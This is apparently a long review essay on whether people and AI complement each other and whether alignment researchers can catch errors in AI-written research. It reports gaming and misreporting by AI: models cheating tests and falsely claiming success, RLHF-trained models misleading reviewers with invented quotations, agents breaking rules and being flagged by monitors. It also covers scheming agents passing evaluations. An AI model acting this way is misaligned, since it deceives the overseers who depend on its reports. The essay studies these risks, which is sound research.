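The two teams overlap, and Jain is also the lead author of the later study, so different views about what to measure probably don't explain the difference. The quality of the confidence score explains some of the difference. Jain's team trained a model for this one task and ran it 50 times on each sentence to measure how often it reached the same verdict. The model was right on about 92% of the sentences where it was confident and on 60.5% of the rest. Shi's team used general-purpose models and at most five attempts, across eight very different tasks, and the same confidence score can mean different things from one task to another.

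The choice of items also matters. Jain's sentences came from ordinary use of a chatbot, so most were easy for the AI and the difficult ones stood out. Shi's team looked for tasks on which models scored below 70%, and its most common reason for rejecting a dataset was that models already did too well on it. This leaves more errors for people to correct, but probably also more items on which the model is wrong without any sign of uncertainty.

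Jain's result may slightly overstate the gain, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it. They acknowledge this, and a range of other thresholds also worked. This is unlikely to be the main reason the two studies differ, since Shi and colleagues also picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results and still found no gain on average.

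*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same result as Shi's study. Combining people's and the AI's answers based on confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the items, and the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. When the AI was unsure and showed people its two best answers, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. They improved mainly by accepting more of its correct suggestions, not by catching more of its errors.

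Fact-checking may suit this approach. Shi's data include 240 test questions that require looking up facts, and on these, combining people with AI did work for one of the models. Sonnet alone was right on 81.2% of them, unaided committees on 80.4%, and the two together on about 86%. Adding people to Gemini, which scored 89.2% alone, made almost no difference.

Shi and colleagues suggest two kinds of help to try next: showing raters the evidence without the model's verdict, and asking for their judgment before they see any advice. They want to test both on questions that the model gets wrong with high confidence, because a system that uses the model's confidence to decide which questions a person should check would never select those.

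## Alignment researchers who judge AI-written research

Those experiments scored people's answers against an answer key. Alignment researchers mostly work without one, which makes it hard to tell how good their judgment is, let alone whether AI has changed it.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten alignment researchers to judge research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The model started with 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to research fellows. It generated questions that might have prompted those proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer the questions. The researchers judged 135 of the new proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

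One proposal was to measure how much clues such as delays help a model get around its safeguards. In tests of whether safeguards can stop such a model, the people who play the attacker get a description of the safeguards, but a model running under them might also notice these clues. To judge an idea like this, a researcher has to guess whether the effect is large, whether somebody has already measured it, and whether the answer would change what anyone does.

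The ten researchers had six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for individual reading and four for discussion.

Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher preferred the same one of two proposals as someone in the other pair, who had not been in the same discussion. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

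| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The study's main finding is that agreement rose from 53% to 68% with discussion and a filter for strong confidence. The 15-point rise can't be credited to discussion alone, which left overall agreement about the same, at 49%. The 68% covers only the judgments that researchers still felt strongly about after discussion, which supplied 65 of the 353 comparisons. Agreement among confident judgments rose from 59% to 68%, but with so few comparisons, that rise could easily be chance.

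A model sorted the recorded discussions by the cause of each disagreement. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one person didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix these problems. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

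To build a test for models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, because one would otherwise have been in 40 of 166 pairs. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The more usual measure gives 83%, but it requires a second person who scored both proposals, so it covers only 50 of the pairs.

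The 77% therefore applies to unusually clear cases. For the kind of choice researchers face when reading a new batch of AI-written ideas, the figure is closer to 53%.

### What agreement can show about being right

Two researchers can agree and both be wrong. To see how agreement relates to accuracy, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability a, independently of the others. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

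agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If researchers agree 53% of the time, each is right about 62% of the time. That rises to 80% at 68% agreement and 87% at 77% agreement. So the low starting figure doesn't show that the researchers were guessing. It also follows that a judge who was always right would match only about 87% of the answers in the final test.

These estimates are too high if the researchers share mistakes. All ten came from the MATS fellowship or the Constellation research center, and people who learned the field together may overrate the same ideas. The formula also assumes there is a right answer, but when two people disagree because one cares more about novelty, perhaps neither has made an error.

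AI can raise agreement while making judgment worse. In an invented example, researchers who are each right 62% of the time start asking a model which proposal is better, and follow its answer half the time. The model does no better than a coin toss. In a quarter of cases, two researchers both follow it and must agree. In half of cases only one follows it, and they agree 50% of the time. In the remaining quarter they agree 53% of the time, as before:

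0.25 × 100% + 0.50 × 50% + 0.25 × 53% = 63%

Agreement between researchers has gone up by ten points, but each researcher is now right only 56% of the time. A research team that tracked agreement between its reviewers would mistake the increase for progress. In Shi's study, the mistakes of AI-assisted committees also came to overlap more with the model's.

Real improvements are also hard to detect when agreement starts so low. If AI help raised each researcher's accuracy from 62% to 72%, agreement would rise only from 53% to 60%. An experimenter would need about 780 independent comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. With an answer key, the same improvement in accuracy would take about 340 judgments per group to detect. Baig and colleagues had 370 comparisons before discussion, and those were not independent, because the same people and proposals recurred.

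### Models as judges of research

Baig and colleagues gave the 92 pairs to 19 language models. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' answer 60% of the time. The others ranged from about 41% upwards, and none differed clearly from chance.

Even the 60% might be luck. If all 19 models had answered independently and at random, there would be about a 40% chance of the best score being that high. But luck explains less well why Fable 5 did better the more it reasoned. Its score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, with a similar rise when it scored proposals one at a time.

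The researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models saw the same instructions but often judged by that anyway, which explains some of their errors. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. It therefore did worst on the kind of comparison a researcher needs when asking a model to rank several answers to one question.

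The comparison also slightly favors the people, because the 77% comes from researchers who had discussed each proposal with a colleague, while the models worked alone. Letting several models debate might help, although Jain's raters gained nothing from a debate between AIs.

Models do much better when they can find out from an experiment that they are wrong. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI development, while a separate agent wrote the code. Each model could see its results before designing the next experiment. Its score depended on what it achieved with limited computing, regardless of whether anyone agreed with its choices. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach the expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours of computing.

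The two tests used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. A model that designs a bad experiment in Sherburn's test gets a poor result and can try something else. In Baig's test, the model has to predict a project's value from a page or two of text. Alignment researchers need both abilities, but they can check a model's work much more easily when there is a score.

### Agents that try their own ideas

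In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to train it out of a small open model. Each agent would read the literature, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes and share its score with the others.

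The agents never saw the test questions, and one test for each failure was hidden from them entirely. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. They had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the ten. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

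This shows that the agents are useful, but it is weaker evidence of who has better ideas. The researchers submitted each method once and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per failure. If the ideas had all come from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison.

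The large number of attempts is an advantage, though, because they are cheap. Five agents running for 6.4 hours cost about $130 in model fees, or about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents do better when they start from a researcher's idea. They ran the agents 30 times with a human idea and 30 times without one, and the scores were similar. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

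That is limited evidence that these agents no longer need experienced researchers to choose where to start on a problem like this, because the agents could drop the human idea after giving it a fair try, and in both sets of runs they had already read a survey of human research on the problem. People had also decided which failures to work on, which tests to use and what counted as cheating. These decisions mattered, because when the agents optimized for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

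Researchers who get their ideas from agents may see less variety than they expect. Of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. An AI judge rated human ideas as no more original, giving them a novelty score of 36 out of 100, compared with 39 for the agents' winning method. When Chen and colleagues made the agents reject unoriginal proposals, the winning method's novelty score rose to 64. That method did worse in a broader audit of sycophancy than the winner found without this requirement, but the same requirement produced a much better method for reducing power seeking.

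Some agents broke the rules, and the researchers found out because AI monitors read the transcripts after each run and flagged suspicious ones.

In an early trial closer to how a company might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for the same audit, so the score may overstate the quality of its work. A person deciding whether to use the result would have to judge how much the audit leaves out, which they could not learn by running the agents again.

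### What researchers still do themselves

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar division of labor. AI would take on "number-go-up" tasks, where anyone can measure how well the work was done. People would decide which numbers are worth improving, work out how an AI might cause harm, and interpret surprising results.

This is a sensible way to use both, but it leaves people with the work that is hardest to check. Choosing what is worth measuring is similar to the task in Baig's study, where the ten researchers agreed 53% of the time. This approach also relies on someone noticing that a result is surprising, which is difficult without a prior expectation.

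A researcher has good reason to predict the result before the AI runs anything. A deception rate of 2% may look believable on its own, but a researcher who had written down "about 10%" would have a reason to check the code. People also commonly search hard for bugs when a result disappoints them, and often stop looking when they get the result they hoped for. A written prediction can correct for this bias. A team could therefore decide in advance which results, good or bad, will make someone read the code.

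Chen's agents had to follow a version of this rule. Each wrote a short paper on its method before training, and the system locked the text so the agent couldn't invent a justification after seeing its score. Human researchers could lock their own predictions the same way in a few minutes per experiment. Buçinca's experiment gives some support for thinking first. People who had to do so corrected more of the AI's errors, though they were choosing ingredients for meals rather than judging research.

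Whether researchers should still read AI-written code is more controversial. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describes stages of automation in which people gradually stop reviewing code. When something goes wrong, they ask what information the model was missing and supply it next time. He says Anthropic is at the stage where this shift begins.

Researchers have reason to read the code because the instructions for an experiment never settle every choice. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to measure how often a model lies, and the model sometimes refuses to answer. The agent has to count each refusal as honest, count it as a lie, or leave it out. All three choices produce working code that will pass an automated test. The agent may mention its choice in a summary, but the summary is not an independent check on the code because the same agent wrote both.

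The main argument against having researchers judge AI-written research themselves is the time it takes. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than a few people could read carefully. The team had another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code for every method and reject any method whose code didn't match its description. But a checker built on the same model as the agents may misunderstand the same things.

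Researchers who can read only some of the code should probably start with the part that computes the scores, because a bug there affects every method, while a bug in one method usually spoils only one result. Agents that search for high scores will also tend to find the methods that benefit from a scoring bug.

Alignment researchers already use AI to work on their own measurement software, as Anthropic did when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.6. Baig and colleagues used Claude and GPT models to write evaluation and analysis code, search the literature and edit their paper. They say they reviewed all of this work and take responsibility for it.

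Readers can learn from a statement like that who is responsible, but not how well the review worked. Research teams could report how many errors they found in AI-written code, who or what found each one, and how late in the project. If most errors turned up only after a strange result, the routine review was probably missing a lot. Keeping such a log would take little effort, though it would still leave out errors that nobody found.

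### An experiment on catching errors

None of the studies described so far tested whether alignment researchers catch more errors with AI than without it. Baig and colleagues measured whether researchers agreed with each other, and Chen and colleagues compared researchers' ideas with those of AI agents. The studies that compared people with and without AI mostly used doctors, programmers or raters hired online.

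A suitable experiment would give alignment researchers short reports like those AI agents now produce, each with the code, the data, a sample of transcripts and a conclusion. Half the reports would be sound, and the other half would each contain one error serious enough to change the conclusion, such as a script that drops failed runs, a comparison between groups that differ in more than the variable being tested, or a claim that goes beyond the data.

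The experimenters would need to know which errors, if any, each report contains. This is easy if they plant the errors themselves, and a benchmark by Gan and colleagues (2026) for detecting and fixing sabotage in machine-learning research code might supply some of the material. But some of the reports should contain mistakes that an AI really made, which the experimenters could find by having two people redo a finished project from scratch.

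Each researcher would review a randomly chosen set of reports with an AI assistant and the rest without one. They would have the same amount of time for each report, and would know that some contained errors but not how many. For each report, they would say whether the conclusion holds, point to any error they found and state their confidence. They would have to point to the error because someone can reject a flawed report for the wrong reason.

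The AI should also review every report on its own, so the experimenters can calculate the correction rate (q0) and the agreement rate on correct answers (q1), and test for complementarity. Counting how often people reject sound reports would show whether they had become better at spotting errors or just more suspicious.

Sixty researchers reviewing 12 reports each would produce 180 reviews of flawed reports with AI and 180 without. If researchers caught 60% of the errors alone and 45% with AI, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the reviews were independent. At one hour per review and the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, the researchers' time would cost $108,000.

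Measuring q0 precisely would be harder. If the AI alone missed half of the errors, only 90 reviews in each condition would involve an error it had missed, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. One solution is to include more errors that the AI misses, as Taib and colleagues did with mammograms, and report those cases separately.

To detect deskilling, the same researchers could review new reports without AI six months later. A comparison group would be hard to find because few researchers would give up AI for that long, judging by METR's trouble getting developers to work without it. A more realistic study might randomly assign half of the researchers to work without AI one day a week. That would test whether regular practice protects their skills, and the result would be easier to act on.

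Reviewing finished reports doesn't test whether someone can choose a good project. Somebody could carry out two proposals to find out which is better. The proposals that Baig and colleagues started from were each designed for one or two people over four months, with up to $15,000 of computing a month, so carrying out a pair could cost $120,000 before salaries.

Researchers could run a much quicker version with Chen's setup. They would read descriptions of two training methods and predict which will score higher, with AI advice on some pairs and without it on others. Each method takes about 30 minutes to train, so they could learn the answer the same day. This would only test judgment about problems that have a score, but it would show whether researchers get better at knowing when to overrule the AI after learning which of its predictions were wrong.

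## Why errors in AI-written alignment research may be harder to catch

An experiment with planted errors would show how well alignment researchers review AI-written work today. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, expect reviewing to get harder as agents take over more of the research. They argue that reviewing could fail badly even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

### An argument without sabotage

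The plan they criticize starts with an AI agent that isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The agent and a team of researchers study the next, more capable agent and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming either. If the estimate is high enough, the company releases the new agent and uses it to help assess its successor. People do a smaller share of the research each time.

This plan could fail because the first agent was scheming after all and sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent and everyone knows it. Bowkis and colleagues set both of those cases aside. They worry that researchers will be confident they have succeeded when they haven't, and their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

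1. The safety estimate depends on judgments that people make badly, such as how much a test on one model reveals about a more capable one.
2. Neither human reviewers nor agents trained on human ratings will reliably notice when such a judgment is wrong.
3. Errors in agents' research will be harder to notice than errors in human research.
4. In most fields, later work exposes mistakes like these. In alignment, a company may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake, and the harm may be irreversible.

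They conclude that agents have to make these judgments well the first time, and that training them on human approval can't ensure it.

The repeated handovers make a small error rate more serious. If each assessment had an independent 3% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten rounds would be 26% (1 − 0.97^10). After that mistake, a scheming agent would help assess its successors.

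### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The argument relies on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has a clear test of success, and experts agree on whether an answer passes. A fuzzy task has no such test, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

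Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognize buses reliably. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks have no clear test of success, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Deciding what a paper implies about the next model is probably one of these. Judging which of two proposals is better is another. The ten researchers in Baig's study agreed only 53% of the time before discussion.

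Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all make the same systematic mistakes. If nine reviewers are each right 62% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote among them is right 77% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 62% of the time.

A task with clear success criteria can still have parts that require judgment. An agent that searches for bad behavior in a model has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret each transcript and what to put in the summary. Its code can run without errors even if any of these choices is poor.

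### What training for approval leaves behind

Companies train models partly on human ratings, so models learn to avoid the mistakes that raters notice. The mistakes that remain are disproportionately ones raters miss. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimization pressure.

Training that mostly removes the errors reviewers would catch doesn't necessarily make the research worse. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 60. Training removes 50 of those 60, but only 5 of the 40 that reviewers would miss. Reviewers now catch 10 of the 45 remaining errors, so the share they catch drops from 60% to 22%, although they are as good at reviewing as before. But fewer errors get past them, 35 instead of 40. The training does harm when it creates new errors that are hard to see, or when people trust the reports more because they find so few errors in them.

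*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this kind of harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a "reward model" to predict which outputs people will approve of, then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The researchers used two tasks. In one, a small language model answered a two-option question about a long story and argued for its answer. Reviewers hired online could read the story and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students tended to write only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

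| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers that reviewers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but reviewers approved their work more often. In the first row, reviewers ended up wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, which is worse than random guessing. The trained models sometimes invented quotations from the story to support a wrong answer. Their programs became harder to read, and the faulty ones more often passed the reviewers' tests.

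### The missing stories

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later tried to build on this experiment, whose results had looked like good evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. They noticed that the model they had trained gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They explain why in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, which had published the original study.

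The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before the main model received them. By an estimate made with GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Training could therefore still teach the main model to write convincing answers, but had little chance of teaching it to answer correctly.

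Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result, which may also have depended on the older model.

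They re-ran only the version with general chatbot preferences and did not repeat the human study. The code for the programming task also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that cutting long inputs short is common when computing power is limited, and that it hid the story from the reward model on purpose, to represent reviewers who have no time to check a long source.

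I think the study is now weak evidence about ordinary training but still informative about tasks that nobody can supervise. The reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is an extreme version of the situation Bowkis and colleagues describe. In the corrected experiment it could, and training made the main model more accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the main model usually couldn't find the right answer either, whereas a research agent often can and may find that answer the easiest to defend.

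### Unfamiliar mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make "alien" mistakes, which a human colleague would not make and a reviewer would not think to look for. One example is the agent that gives away a test in its file name. They also mention that models can sometimes tell from subtle clues who wrote a text. A model might therefore realize from the style of the instructions alone that it is being tested.

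This is plausible, but most of the errors the researchers cite from current models are familiar. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. People under pressure do both, and the researchers say many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

Unfamiliar mistakes can also make human review more useful. In Shi's study, a model's mistakes overlapped less with people's than with a second model's. Someone who would never make a certain mistake may spot it at once if they look in the right place. Reviewers can also learn which mistakes a model tends to make and add them to a checklist, although they may have to start again when a new model makes different ones.

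No study has directly compared how well researchers catch errors in AI-written and human-written alignment work. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give safety researchers AI outputs, some of them faulty, without telling them which. If the researchers missed fairly simple flaws, we shouldn't expect them to catch complex ones. The author now thinks the proposal mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that something similar might work.

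### Mistakes that models share

A second AI opinion may add less than it seems to. Copies of a model have the same training data and weights (the numbers adjusted during training), and even different models learn from much of the same text. Human researchers who check each other's work have usually read different things and made different mistakes in the past.

AI-written work still needs careful review. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, according to an earlier report on the project, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). But a model may be biased when it reviews its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery,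 Bowman and Feng, 2024), which Bowkis and colleagues cite, found that language models favor text they wrote themselves.

A team that uses the same model to write and review research should take that preference seriously, but it is only indirect evidence of shared errors. A model may prefer its own work for its style and still catch a wrong number in it. To measure the overlap, the team could count how often a copy of the writing model, a different model and a person each miss the writing model's errors.

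### Ten papers and one assumption

Shared errors matter most when someone combines many results into one estimate. Suppose ten AI-written papers each report that the next model isn't scheming. Reviewers check the methods and judge that each paper has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would produce this result even if the model were scheming.

If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten papers have one is

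0.1^10 = 1 in 10 billion

But suppose all ten also rely on the same theory of how models behave, which the reviewers took for granted. There is a 10% chance that the theory is false, and if it is, none of the papers is worth anything. The chance that all ten are flawed is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.1^10 ≈ 10%

To see what this does to the safety estimate, suppose the researchers had put the chance of scheming at 30% before reading any of the papers. If f is the chance that every paper is flawed, and a sound paper always gives the right answer, Bayes' rule gives

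chance of scheming = 0.30 × f / (0.30 × f + 0.70)

| Papers reporting "not scheming" | Chance of scheming, if flaws are independent | Chance of scheming, allowing for the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 4.1% |
| 10 | about 1 in 23 billion | 4.1% |

After the third paper, more papers of the same kind barely change the chance of scheming, and a thousand would still leave it at about 4%. An experiment that tested the theory itself and cut its chance of being false from 10% to 5% would lower the chance of scheming to 2.1%. A reviewer who already has many papers from agents may therefore do more good by looking for what they have in common than by checking another.

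The radiologists made a similar mistake with only two pieces of evidence when they treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. With hundreds of papers, the connections are harder to find. Two papers that use the same technique obviously share a weakness, but others may share an assumption that nobody has written down. Bowkis and colleagues add that a whole group of papers can fail at once if the next model gains an ability they had all ruled out, such as influencing its own training.

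Human research has this problem too, because people in a small field share teachers, methods and theories. Agents add another source of overlap, and they can produce papers much faster than people can work out how the papers are related.

### Too much to read, or too strange to follow

More research means less time to review each paper and more errors in total, even if each paper is as good as before. There is good evidence from ordinary software for the loss of review time. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as output doubled.

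Even when there are too many reports to read, people can measure their quality by checking a random sample. But the sample won't show whether the reports share an assumption, and it may miss one bad report that matters more than the rest. Researchers can make the reading manageable by letting an agent pick the most important papers, but then they depend on the agent's judgment of what is important.

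Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new pieces of work. Another agent would read only those and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the condensed work would score higher if the predictions were more accurate. This could save reviewers a lot of time, since they would have less to search for errors. But they would still have to find the errors themselves, because condensed work that faithfully reproduced a wrong conclusion would score just as well as work that reproduced a correct one.

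Agents may eventually also produce arguments that people can't follow at all, perhaps because the arguments use concepts no human has learned. This concern is mostly about future systems, and evidence from current research can't settle it. If it happens, training reviewers or giving them more time will help little, and they will need a way to check a result without understanding how the AI reached it.

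### When a reviewer finds out

A radiologist who judges a mammogram clear can learn from a biopsy or a later cancer that it was not. Alignment researchers get feedback like this for only part of their work.

| Judgment | What could show that it was wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| This mammogram is clear | A biopsy, or a later cancer | Within weeks or years |
| This training method lowers a sycophancy score | Running the method again | The same day |
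| The score reflects how the model treats real users | New tests, or complaints after release | Months later, if at all |
| The next model isn't scheming | Possibly nothing before it causes harm | Perhaps too late |

Medical feedback has gaps too. Endoscopists usually don't hear about growths that nobody saw, and many chest conditions have no definitive test. Alignment researchers do learn from some failures, such as the incidents in cybersecurity tests that made Anthropic less certain about its models, but those failures were visible and recoverable. Researchers would get no such warning from a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage, and nobody can safely test it by giving it that chance.

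*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when we should trust an expert's intuition. Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick decisions were often right. The two psychologists agreed that intuition can be trusted only when the situation contains regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

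Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself. A safety reviewer could make a milder version of this mistake by approving report after report and treating the absence of known problems as proof of good judgment, when nobody had looked for problems.

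Judged by these conditions, an alignment researcher's sense that some code looks wrong deserves a fair amount of trust, because code has regular patterns and running it often reveals mistakes. A sense that a result will hold for the next model deserves less trust, because the researcher may have seen only a few such predictions tested and companies keep changing how they train models.

Researchers could create some of the missing feedback. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects whose results are too recent for the AI to have learned in training. Researchers who also didn't know the results could judge each project from its early notes, with or without AI, and then find out how it ended. A few dozen cases a year would be much less practice than a radiologist gets, but more than most alignment researchers get now.

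### How much of alignment is ordinary science

Carlsmith is more optimistic, because he thinks much of alignment research is like biology or physics. Researchers run an experiment, propose an explanation, and test what else the explanation predicts. People have a good record of evaluating such work, even when no single number measures its quality. He also expects companies that want to automate other sciences to help, since they too will need ways to evaluate AI-written research.

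He adds that the first goal is an AI that matches the best human experts at alignment research, not one that far exceeds them. If people can recognize good work from an expert, they should have a reasonable chance of recognizing it from an AI at the same level. Thousands of such AIs could then test ways of evaluating the harder, more conceptual research.

Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with human experts. We usually have good reason to believe that a colleague was trying to get a paper right, and this makes up for some of what we can't check. We may not have the same assurance about an AI, so its papers have to pass a stricter review.

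He disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it may seem. He accepts that combining experimental results into a judgment about safety is partly conceptual work, and that people have a poor record of evaluating such work. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues think that combining the results could go catastrophically wrong even if every experiment is sound. The ten-paper example supports their point, because each paper could pass a careful review and the conclusion drawn from all ten could still be far too reassuring.

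A comment on his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* raises another difference from ordinary science. Companies can ultimately use objective measures such as revenue to judge whether AI is becoming more capable, and they can try again after a failure. Alignment depends on human judgment that may be faulty, and a serious failure might leave no second chance.

People may also discount AI-written research because they know it contains errors. Safety estimates would then stay cautious, and the main downside would be a lot of research that changes nobody's mind. Someone who read the ten papers and refused to go below a 4% chance of scheming would be about right. But they would have to know roughly how much to discount the papers, which depends on the shared assumption they haven't found. People also don't always act on their doubts. The students in Skitka's study underrated the flight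 aid and followed it anyway.

### What a proof checker can settle

People can correct errors in crisp work such as mathematics. Current models sometimes write convincing but false proofs, which Bowkis and colleagues list among the models' known errors. A wrong sign in such a proof is easy to overlook, but once somebody points it out, mathematicians can agree on whether it breaks the proof. According to Carlsmith, people have historically been fairly good at judging whether mathematics is correct, even without a computer to check it.

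Mathematicians can also write a proof as code and let a computer check it. One program for this, Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Persuasive writing doesn't affect the result, and the program can check hundreds of proofs without becoming less accurate. It can also verify an argument that no person understands. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

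Alignment researchers can use similar checks for parts of their work. A program can confirm that every test run has a score, that the numbers in a paper match the data, and that no input was cut off. It can't check whether the next model is scheming, because nobody has defined scheming precisely enough for a program to test for it.

The dispute over the missing stories involved both kinds of question. The cut-off text was a crisp error that anyone could find by reading the code closely enough. One reader of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* asked Claude Fable 5 to look for bugs in the original code, and it found the cut-off text and some other possible problems, which the reader hadn't checked. This is a hopeful sign for AI-assisted review, although the critique was already public and the reader knew there was something to find.

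The two teams agree on what the code did, so looking for more bugs won't settle their remaining disagreement, which is about whether using a judge who never sees the story is a mistake or a realistic way to represent a busy reviewer.
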